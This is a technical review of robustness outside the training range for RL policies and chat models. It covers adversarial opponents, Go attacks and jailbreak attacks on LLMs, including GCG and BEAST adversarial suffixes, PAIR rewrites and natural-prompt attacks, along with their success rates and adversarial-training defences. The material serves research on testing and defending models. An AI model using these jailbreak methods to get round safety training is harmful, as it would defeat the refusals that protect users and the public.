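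In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained a HalfCheetah agent with domain randomisation, multiplying its torso mass by 0.5 to 1.5 and its friction by 0.1 to 0.9. Tested over the same range, the agent had an average return of 3,864, compared with 5,659 for an agent trained only on the standard robot. The randomised agent had learned to run well at very low friction but did badly elsewhere. When the friction range was 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method they tested.

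The standard agent had trained at a friction multiplier of 1, which is outside the range of 0.1 to 0.9, so it did better outside its training range than the randomised agent did inside its own. A trade-off between settings can't fully explain this, because the randomised agent could have learned the standard agent's policy and achieved a higher average. Training must have failed to find a good policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame the difficulty of optimisation.

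### Inside and outside the range of physical parameters

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated interpolation from extrapolation by building three versions of each of six control tasks. The fixed version keeps every physical parameter at its standard value. The random version draws each parameter from an interval around that value, and the extreme version draws every parameter from two intervals on either side of the random one. HalfCheetah's motor power, for example, is 0.9 in the fixed version, 0.7 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.5 to 0.7 or 1.1 to 1.3 in the extreme version.

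The study measures the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. Interpolation means training and testing on the random version. EPOpt, one of the methods compared, updates the policy using only the 10% of episodes with the lowest return. RL² uses a network with memory that also receives earlier actions and rewards, so it can identify its current environment. A2C is another standard actor-critic algorithm.

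| Method | Fixed version | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1% | 76.6% | 63.7% |
| PPO | 78.2% | 70.6% | 48.4% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4% | 85.2% | 59.3% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8% | 46.3% | 33.5% |

Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalise better than specialised methods. EPOpt with PPO is an exception, with gains from the three tasks with continuous actions. Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On CartPole, A2C succeeded in 100% of interpolation tests and scored 93.6% for extrapolation. On Hopper, PPO scored 85.5% in the fixed version, 39.7% for interpolation and 10.4% for extrapolation.

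The extrapolation column is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents trained only on the fixed version. It therefore reflects both how well agents trained on a range of environments perform outside that range and how poorly agents perform without such training. For example, if an agent trained on the random version succeeded in 60% of extreme environments, but the two rates for fixed training were 60% and 20%, the reported figure would be about 42%. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that agents with fixed training would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

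### Giving harder physics more weight

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine a range of simulators with a worst-case calculation. Their method, RAPO, protects against every distribution of next states within a limited distance of the simulator's own. They measure that distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The worst expected value within a budget ε is

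$$\sup_{\eta \ge 0}\Big\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\}$$

where p̂ is the simulator's distribution, V is the value of the next state, and η controls how much extra weight the bad outcomes receive. If two next states are equally likely and have values of 100 and 80, the ordinary average is 90. At a budget of 0.33, the worst distribution gives the bad state a probability of about 88%, which lowers the average to about 82. The formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search for the single number η, and a second network learns to predict that number.

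The physics simulator is deterministic, so the spread of next states comes from running many copies with different parameters. RAPO also draws copies more often when the policy's expected value in them is low, subject to another limit on KL divergence, whereas domain randomisation draws all copies equally often.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2d by scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque, one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their standard values, treating 0.8 to 1.2 as the training range. RAPO performed about as well as PPO inside that range. Outside it, RAPO's performance declined only modestly while PPO's collapsed, and RAPO also had higher returns than domain randomisation, RARL and EPOpt. Removing either of RAPO's two components made it less robust. Changing one parameter at a time is an easier form of extrapolation than Packer and colleagues' extreme environments.

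A harder test used a four-rotor drone carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The out-of-range test doubled both maximums, as well as the random forces and torques. The table gives the root-mean-square distance between the load and its intended path.

| Method | Error in range | Error out of range | Crashes out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
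| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

RAPO's error rose by less than 2 cm, while the other methods' errors rose by 5 to 11 cm. The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which probably makes the methods that crashed often look better than they are. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report 20 flights per method, but rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with that number. Even if RAPO completed all 20, its true crash rate could be as high as 14%, so its advantage over domain randomisation in crashes may be due to chance.

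### Overfitting to one adversary

A trained adversary may find only one of several ways to hurt the policy. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east while an adversary controls the wind. The adversary can produce a strong wind from the north or the south, but if it always chooses the north, the robot learns to lean north and then falls when the wind stops or comes from the south.

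In their experiments, the adversary could add an action of up to a quarter of the agent's maximum to the agent's own. They trained several agent-adversary pairs from different random starting points and then swapped the adversaries. Each agent did well against its own adversary and far worse against any of the others. All the adversaries had the same limits, so these failures happened inside the training range, like the ATLA agent's failure on Ant.

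To remedy this, Vinitsky and colleagues train the agent against a population of adversaries. Each episode uses one adversary chosen at random, and only the agent and that adversary learn from the episode. If the agent overfits to one adversary, another can exploit the resulting weakness. Agents trained against three adversaries withstood the swaps. This could simply mean that the adversaries were weaker, so they also tested the agents on robots whose body parts had unusual combinations of friction. The adversaries probably could not have reproduced these changes.

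| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Using a population of adversaries instead of a single one clearly helped on Hopper, helped somewhat on HalfCheetah, and made almost no difference on Ant. On Hopper, performance rose up to three adversaries and then tended to fall, perhaps because each adversary had fewer episodes to learn from.

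Training with a single adversary did not help consistently. It nearly doubled Hopper's return in this table, but when the friction of the whole robot and the mass of its torso changed, the return was slightly lower than with no adversary (1,094 compared with 1,182). Pinto and colleagues found a clearer benefit, possibly because they picked the points where their adversary could push.

### Opponents that win by lying down

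In a competitive game, an attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors or motors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned to wrestle, take penalty kicks or run past a blocker. These victims had trained by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The attacker held a victim's policy fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, using only the victim's actions.

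In the running game, the new opponent lay on the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The opponent won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical value. The runner then won 99% of its games against the opponent on the ground, although it did worse against the normal blocker than when it could see. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, which the opponent had made harmful without falsifying any reading.

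Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange behaviour would confuse the victims by using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in the wrestling and running tasks, so strange behaviour alone did not beat the victims there. Random opponents also made the internal activity of the victims' networks almost as atypical as the adversaries did, which supports this conclusion. In the penalty shootout, however, random and motionless goalkeepers won 30 to 50% of games, possibly because the kickers often missed anyway.

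The Overcooked agents, by contrast, lost most of their score to random changes. This may be because the wrestlers had trained against many versions of their opponents, while the cooks had always started in the same kitchen.

In the running game, training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained against the adversary alone lost its ability to play against normal opponents, but mixing in normal games mostly prevented this. However, when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had. The new adversaries tripped the runner with their bodies instead of using the original method, which suggests the retraining had at least removed the earlier weakness.

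### Hardened Go programs

Victims can lose to adversarial opponents even when they are very good at their games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied the board game Go, which programs play far better than people. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, though the attacker lost to amateurs. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around some of the attacker's own, then capturing the ring, which KataGo had wrongly evaluated as safe.

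Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was by KataGo's developer, who had added positions with such rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the usual convolutional networks caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each program, letting them query its network but not see its weights. KataGo plans each move by searching through possible continuations, and a "visit" is one step of that search. It plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits.

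| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
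| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, apparently because it predicted that it could recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. The other attackers in the table all used rings, which differed in size and shape in ways a human player could easily handle. KataGo's strengthened network had stopped losing to the original attacker, so it had learned to counter some rings but not rings in general.

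The defences still had some effect. The program from the nine rounds beat every attacker from earlier rounds. Extra search almost eliminated its losses to the separately trained attacker, but did not stop the final-round attacker from beating it. Training the final-round attacker took 26% as much computation as training the program, and training the separately trained attacker took less than 5%.

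A new opponent in Go makes only legal moves, so self-play could in principle have explored all of its behaviours, but training didn't find the damaging ones. By contrast, the designer excluded heavier loads and longer cables when choosing the training range, and can include them by widening it.

More varied training helped against all three kinds of change, but it is much easier to vary physics than opponents. A simulator can generate new mass and friction values with almost no computation, while each new way of playing requires training an attacker. In the nine rounds of Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, and every attacker still relied on a ring of stones.

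## Language models and longer adversarial prompts

A language model is also a policy, since it observes the text so far and chooses the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway. One common type of jailbreak leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix, a string of tokens that a search program has picked to make a harmful answer more likely. The attacker can use any token in the vocabulary, so the main limit on the attack is the length of the suffix, which corresponds to the budget ε.

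### The square-root rule

Tests in control and vision mostly measure how robustness declines beyond the training budget, without predicting how far it extends. For adversarial suffixes, a 2025 theorem provides such a prediction. It implies that training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M. Training on the shorter suffixes would save a lot of computation, because searching for a long suffix is slow and training has to repeat the search for many prompts. Fu and Wang (2026) later built on this theorem in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*.

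The rule leaves a constant open, so it doesn't promise that training on 11 tokens protects against 120. It does imply that doubling the training length is enough to cover attacks four times as long. The quantity that matters is

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

and a lower value means better protection. Training at length 20 gives a ratio of 0.22 against suffixes of length 20 and 0.55 against suffixes of length 120. Training at length 5 gives 2.19 against length 120.

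### Where the square root comes from

The theorem is about a linear transformer, a much simpler model than a chatbot, with a single attention layer that lacks the usual nonlinear step. Its prompt is a list of N solved examples, each a point x with d entries and an answer y that depends linearly on x, followed by a new point whose answer the model must predict. The attacker controls M further examples at the end of the list and can shift each of their points by up to ε in l2 norm.

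If the entries of x are independent with variance 1, the trained model makes its prediction by averaging y times x over the examples, combining the result with the new point, and multiplying by

$$k = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{d+1}{N+M_{\text{train}}} + \dfrac{\varepsilon^2 d\, M_{\text{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}}$$

With N = 100, d = 5 and ε² = 5, k falls from 0.90 when the model is trained on 5 perturbed examples to 0.57 with 20 and 0.32 with 40. The model becomes robust by responding less to its context, much as the earlier policy scaled down the readings from its noisy tilt sensor.

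Once the last term dominates, and while M is small compared with N, k shrinks in proportion to 1/M_train². An attack on M_test examples can shift the average in proportion to M_test. The squared error it causes therefore grows with M_test²/M_train⁴, which is the fourth power of the ratio. The full bound on the error is

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

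where O(·) hides constant factors. Against suffixes of length 120, moving from training length 5 to 20 divides the last term by 256.

The bound is too loose to guarantee that the trained model performs well. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has an expected error of half the variance of the correct answers, and no attack can increase it. The theorem's bound is always at least twice that variance. It shows how an upper bound on the error changes with the two lengths, but the true error could change differently. The proof also solves a simplified training problem, whose loss is an upper bound on the real loss, and assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the rest of the prompt.

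### Tests on open models

The researchers then tested the rule on five open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model at six suffix lengths from 5 to 50 tokens and attacked it at eight lengths from 5 to 120, which gives 48 combinations per model. Training used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that repeatedly swaps suffix tokens using gradients, and lasted only 125 steps of eight adversarial prompts each. The tests used GCG and BEAST, an attack that builds the suffix one token at a time. The researchers tested 100 instructions and counted an attack on an instruction as successful if any of ten answers was harmful.

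The table gives the correlation between the success rate and the ratio √M_test/M_train.

| Model | GCG | BEAST |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The correlations are strong for the attack used in training and much weaker for BEAST. The reported statistical significance is overstated because the calculation assumes that the 48 results for each model are independent, when they come from only six training runs.

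A high correlation doesn't show that the square root is the right form either, because any quantity that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length would correlate with success. The results for a larger model, Vicuna-13B, allow a stricter test. The table shows GCG's success rate at six of the eight attack lengths.

| Training length | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
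| No training | 92% | 94% | 99% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 5 | 11% | 19% | 30% | 53% | 67% | 68% |
| 20 | 12% | 9% | 11% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

At least for this model, the square-root rule fits the attack success rates much better than the plain ratio of the lengths does. The success rate was 6% when the model was trained at length 20 and attacked at 80. Under the square-root rule, this should be about the same as when it was trained at 5 and attacked at 5, where the rate was 11%. Under the plain ratio, it should be about the same as when it was trained at 5 and attacked at 20, where the rate was 30%.

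The rule is less accurate at longer training lengths. After training at length 20, Vicuna-13B was no more vulnerable to long suffixes than to short ones. Llama-3-8B trained at length 30 complied in 11% of cases under GCG suffixes of length 5 and in 1% at length 120, the opposite of what the rule predicts. Perhaps a long string of odd tokens is easier to recognise than a short one. The linear model has no equivalent of recognising an attack, and each extra perturbed example can only do more damage. For Mistral-7B under BEAST at length 120, training at length 30 gave worse results than training at length 20 (22% compared with 11%), although the ratio was lower.

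The researchers report that training at length 20 reduced attack success by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks of length 120. They don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. For Vicuna-13B, success at length 120 fell from 98% to 7%, a large drop by either measure. At the same length, GCG and BEAST each still succeeded in 11% of attacks on Mistral-7B, while on Llama-3-8B GCG succeeded in 1% and BEAST in 15%. The undefended rates for these two models appear only in plots. For BEAST on Llama-3-8B, a drop of 30 points would require an undefended rate of at least 45%, but a relative drop of 30% would require only about 21%.

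### The same tokens in another place

These experiments change the length of the attack but not its form, since both GCG and BEAST append a string to the end of the prompt. The linear model averages over its examples, so their order doesn't affect its prediction. If real models behaved the same way, robustness to suffixes would extend to the same number of tokens placed elsewhere in the prompt.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied language models adapted as classifiers, for example to detect spam. They trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against ten-token GCG suffixes, then tested them with the adversarial tokens moved elsewhere in the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved slowly with training or stopped improving. When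 the tokens came at the start, robustness did not carry over reliably at any model size. Howe and colleagues ran this second test only once per model because of the compute it required, but the pattern is clear enough to count against generalizing from the linear model to real ones.

Training against GCG made models of every size more robust to BEAST, even though the BEAST suffixes were 25 tokens long. BEAST was the weaker attack in these tests, so this is an easy form of transfer. Training on suffixes of random tokens was much less useful against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and large models benefited less.

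### Training on internal activations

Searching for adversarial text is slow because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small gradient steps. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which its layers then process. Adversarial training can perturb these numbers with projected gradient descent, as it does with images. Researchers call this continuous adversarial training when it perturbs the embeddings, and latent adversarial training when it perturbs activations deeper in the network.

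*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied latent adversarial training to models of up to 7 billion parameters, perturbing the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. This is meant to trigger harmful behaviour without anyone having to find the text that would cause it. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses perturbations that push the model towards particular harmful answers. In its tests against several types of jailbreak, combining latent perturbations with embedding perturbations and ordinary refusal training gave the best average robustness.

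Fu and Wang's experiments give detailed evidence that robustness to embedding perturbations can transfer to text attacks. They trained six models on embedding perturbations with a radius of 0.05 and ran six jailbreak attacks on them, four that append suffixes and two that rewrite the whole request. Average success fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and attack and was below 24% in all of them. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 84.6% to 12.6%. PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request, fell from 64.4% to 7.8%.

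The models also became less useful, some of them much less. A judge model preferred Mistral-7B's answers to those of an older reference model 91% of the time before adversarial training and 16% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell only from 91% to 77%. A model that answers most requests badly will also answer few harmful ones well, so Mistral's low attack success rates are weak evidence of robustness.

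Fu and Wang explain the transfer with another bound for a linear transformer. Their bound on error under input attacks falls as the embedding radius grows, but for a given embedding matrix, a larger radius again pushes the model's predictions towards zero. Their analysis also suggests that the embedding matrix should not stretch some directions far more than others, and they add a penalty for uneven stretching. The penalty raised Vicuna's preference rate from 37% to 65%, but PAIR's success rate doubled to 16%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the preference rate fell from 46% to 30%.

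### Natural prompts outside the training data

A suffix search produces text that few people would write. Harmful requests in ordinary language can also get past a trained model, for example when the attacker translates them or puts them in the past tense. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested such failures with a diffusion language model, which can generate natural prompts likely to lead to a given answer. The table gives attack success rates on Llama3-8B over 100 harmful requests. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

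| Training | GCG | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding perturbations | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent perturbations | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT (text and embeddings) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Generated prompts and embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on embeddings or activations almost eliminated two kinds of attack and barely affected the third. *MixAT* (2025), which introduced the mixed method in the fourth row, had described the method as robust to a wide range of attacks. In the paper's own test on the model Zephyr-7B, BEAST's success rate fell from 87.5% to zero. Conclusions about transfer evidently depend heavily on which unseen attacks the test includes.

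Transfer also failed in the other direction, as a model trained only on generated prompts resisted most of them but remained vulnerable to random variations of a request. Combining generated prompts with embedding perturbations worked best overall, reducing the any-attack rate on Qwen2.5-14B to 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. However, the same diffusion model produced the training and test prompts, so the low rates on generated prompts reflect a wider training range, not transfer beyond it. More varied training prompts also helped. Generated attacks succeeded 54% of the time when training used one generated prompt per harmful behaviour, and 22% of the time when it used sixteen.

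Adversarial training can remove robustness that a model already had. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a deliberately simple rule that the model must never output the word "purple". A fine-tuned Vicuna model obeyed the equivalent rule for 99.6% of prompts in French. After adversarial training on suffixes, it obeyed for 24.6%, about the same as a model with no defence. This result comes from one model and an artificial task, but the training had included ordinary prompts to prevent such side effects.

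Hu and colleagues attribute the failures on natural prompts to gaps in the training data, a problem similar to the one robust classifiers had with shifted images. Their set-up suggests that poor search also plays a part. They limited the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding perturbations, so the perturbation set contains the embeddings of every possible prompt of the same length, including natural ones. The model trained on embedding perturbations alone failed on some prompts that were formally inside its training range because the gradient search, which started from the training prompts, had never reached them.

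## How to test robustness outside the training range

A test can make a policy seem more robust than it is if the test omits the most damaging kind of attack or searches poorly for attacks of that kind. For example, the language models that resisted adversarial suffixes seemed robust until Hu and colleagues attacked them with natural prompts.

### A test procedure

The procedure below is for a policy trained against false observations, but most of it applies to any trained model.

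1. Write down the source threat model: the norm, the budget and its units, the part of the system under attack, the timing and the attacker's knowledge.
2. Measure the return at attack sizes from zero to well past the training budget.
3. Train a new attacker for each policy at each size.
4. Add attacks of other kinds, such as a constant error in one sensor, a tilted camera or a heavier load.
5. Vary how often the attacker acts.
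6. Repeat the test on several policies trained from different random seeds.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a written threat model, a defence's claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. They count a failure as a break of the defence only if it falls within that model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, repeat a related criticism of an earlier benchmark, which used very large perturbations and threat models that the defences hadn't trained against. Reporting results inside and outside the training range separately avoids this problem.

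The sweep should include sizes below the budget, because agents trained at one fixed size can do badly under weaker attacks.

An attacker trained against one policy learns that policy's weaknesses, and one trained at a budget of 0.1 learns to use that budget. Relying on either to test a different policy or budget makes the tested policy look more robust than it is. Old attackers are still useful as additional tests, because any perturbation allowed at 0.1 is also allowed at 0.2. The tester can run attackers trained at each budget against the policy at 0.2 and keep the lower return.

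A single l-infinity budget sets the same error limit for every sensor, which can hide large differences in how much each sensor's errors affect the policy. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, tested a PPO policy on Hopper by adding a constant error to one sensor at a time. Without errors, the policy's return was 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle barely changed it (3,584), but the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 415.

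A test with attacks at every step doesn't show whether ten false readings in a 1,000-step episode are enough to make a robot fall, which matters if real interference is rare.

Running more episodes with one policy reduces the uncertainty about that policy, but it doesn't show how much the result would change if the designer trained the policy again. The last step therefore uses several training runs.

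### Checking that the attack is strong enough

A high return under attack can mean a robust policy or a weak attack. The sweep helps tell them apart, because a large enough attack must succeed. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to confirm that an attack with no size limit succeeds every time, since otherwise they are applying it incorrectly. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) adds that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate falls as its budget grows. Addepalli and colleagues checked their own classifiers this way, and accuracy fell steadily to zero under a seven-step PGD attack. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the harmful perturbations.

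For a policy, the tester first has to define a successful attack, because returns have no natural zero. One option is to feed the policy the same average reading at every step and record its return. An attacker with a large enough budget could report that reading too, so a competent attacker must push the return at least as low. A constant reading soon makes the balancing robot fall, so if the robot stays up under an attack with a huge budget, the attack is weak. The return of a policy that hardly uses its observations would also stay flat as the budget grows, but the constant reading would barely lower it either.

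*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) contains a suspiciously flat curve. The defence passes each image through a randomly chosen filter before it reaches an ImageNet classifier. The first attack in the table ignores the filters, while the others average the gradient over several randomly drawn filters at each step.

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filters | 76.1% | 74.7% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
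| Averages 5 draws | 74.6% | 57.6% | 37.5% | not tested |
| Averages 10 draws | 64.5% | 44.4% | 24.8% | not tested |
| Averages 20 draws | 60.8% | 38.6% | 18.5% | not tested |

Making the first attack ten times larger lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than 18 percentage points. An attack that took the filters into account lowered it far more at 8/255 than the first attack did at 20/255. Accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 draws, so the true figures are probably even lower. The paper's main comparison uses five draws and reports 56.7% accuracy for this classifier at 4/255, 18 points higher than the result with 20 draws. Guesmi and Shafique also checked the gradients and found them well behaved, but such checks don't replace increasing the attacker's effort until the result stops changing.

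Another warning sign is an attack that uses only the model's outputs but beats attacks that use its gradients, since the gradient attacks use more information. Croce and colleagues describe a classifier whose paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and much of the drop came from its only gradient-free attack. Running that attack from 30 starting points lowered accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever the gradient-free attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have run.

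Policies show similar differences between attacks. The next table gives Chen and colleagues' results for ATLA agents on HalfCheetah. The agents had a discounted return of 346 without attack.

| Attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 343 | 345 | 340 | 328 |
| PGD on the estimated value of the state | 344 | 334 | 322 | 296 |
| Largest change of action | 339 | 293 | 233 | 165 |
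| PA-AD | 313 | 244 | 174 | 87 |

With random noise alone, the agents would seem almost unaffected at 0.20. Under PA-AD they lose three quarters of their return.

### Reading a robustness profile

Once the attacks are strong enough, the tester has a robustness profile for each policy. The returns below are invented, and both policies were trained against perturbations of up to 0.1.

| Attack size | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
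|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3,000 | 2,950 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 300 | 100 |
| Policy B | 2,700 | 2,650 | 2,550 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 900 |

Testing only at the training budget would show A's return ahead by 350 but miss its collapse just past that budget. If return changes linearly between test points, the curves cross at about 0.11, so an attack only slightly larger than the training budget reverses the ranking.

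B has the higher plain average, 2,167 to A's 1,742, even though its return is lower at every attack size up to the training budget. The average also depends on which attack sizes the tester chose. If the sweep stops at 0.1, A has the higher average, 2,950 to 2,633. If it stops at 0.15, B's average is slightly higher (2,550 to 2,513), but A has the larger area under the curve divided by the width of the range (2,650 to 2,567). The area is the better summary because it doesn't change much when the tester adds points in one part of the range, but it still weights all attack sizes as if they were equally likely.

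A third summary is the attack size at which a policy loses half its nominal return, which is about 0.14 for A and 0.26 for B. This is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how high the nominal return was. A policy that scores 500 under every attack never loses half its return, but it would be worse than B at every size in the table. The half-return point also doesn't show what happens under larger attacks, where A loses almost all its return.

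If a designer knows something about the likely attacks, comparing the policies' expected average returns is better than using any of these measures. Suppose that a fraction q of episodes faces an attack of size 0.2 and the rest face none. A's average return is 3,000 − 2,700q and B's is 2,700 − 800q, so A is better only if fewer than about 16% of episodes are attacked. If the designer can't estimate q, the whole curve of return against attack size is more useful than any single number.

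*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed reporting a classifier's whole curve of robustness against perturbation size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) later found that rankings at one size can depend heavily on the chosen size and norm. Reporting the whole curve is still uncommon. For example, RobustBench, the leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 for l-infinity attacks and 0.5 for l2 attacks. When *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the size, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under l2 attacks, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under l-infinity attacks.

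Scionis and colleagues obtain a classifier's curve of accuracy against perturbation size from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that changes its answer on each image. Accuracy at size ε is the share of images whose smallest known perturbation is larger than ε, so one run covers every size. They combine several such attacks and keep the smallest perturbation any of them finds. With 4,000 queries per image, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under l2 attacks.

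This shortcut doesn't carry over directly to policies, because damage builds up over an episode and no single change of action counts as failure. A tester could instead choose a return that would be unacceptable and search for the smallest perturbation budget that causes it, but each budget tried would require training a new attacker.

Scionis and colleagues rank defences by the gap between each defence's curve and the best accuracy any tested defence achieves at each perturbation size. In the example above, the best curve follows A up to 0.11 and B after that. The area under A's curve is 31% smaller than the area under the best curve, and B's is 5% smaller. When the gap is measured this way over a common range, the policy with the largest area always has the smallest gap, so the ranking omits the same information as the area does.

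### Results at one degree of shift

Curves also cross like A's and B's in practice, and not only under attack. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to handwritten digits at ten evenly spaced levels. They used more than 20 algorithms to train networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise. For each algorithm, they picked the three networks that did best at level 4 and tested them at higher levels.

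| Network and training | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

CAD, Mixup and spectral decoupling are training methods meant to help networks cope with unfamiliar data. The two ResNet-50 rows are almost equal at level 4 but 22 points apart at level 6. That gap is uncertain because the three ordinary networks varied by about 15 points at level 6, but the small networks show a similar pattern with much less variation. Testing only at level 4 would have made CAD look slightly better, but it was 11 points worse than Mixup at level 6.

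Performance under strong shifts does not reliably predict performance under mild ones. Training on heavily shifted images sometimes protected a network against all milder shifts, but in other cases it made the network perform worse under them.

These tests used classifiers and random noise, so they don't show how often the problem occurs for policies under attack. But their results make it hard to justify testing at only one perturbation size.

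### Many attackers at one budget

The most thorough recent test of robust policies, by Andam and colleagues, used 2,328 attackers per agent but only one attack size per task. Each attacker had different hyperparameters and ran for 1,000 episodes. PA-AD supplied 1,296 of the attackers, SA-RL 600 and Robust SARSA 432. SA-RL is the kind of learned attacker that ATLA trains against. Robust SARSA learns a Q-function for the fixed policy and uses it to find damaging observations.

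The results support using several kinds of attacker. Robust SARSA did the most damage to 13 of the 24 agents (eight methods in three tasks), SA-RL to eight and PA-AD to three, although PA-AD had the most attackers and took the most computation. Many, but not all, of the differences were small. One Walker2d agent had a return of 1,603 under PA-AD and at least 2,667 under the other two attacks, so leaving out PA-AD would have overstated its worst-case return by two thirds.

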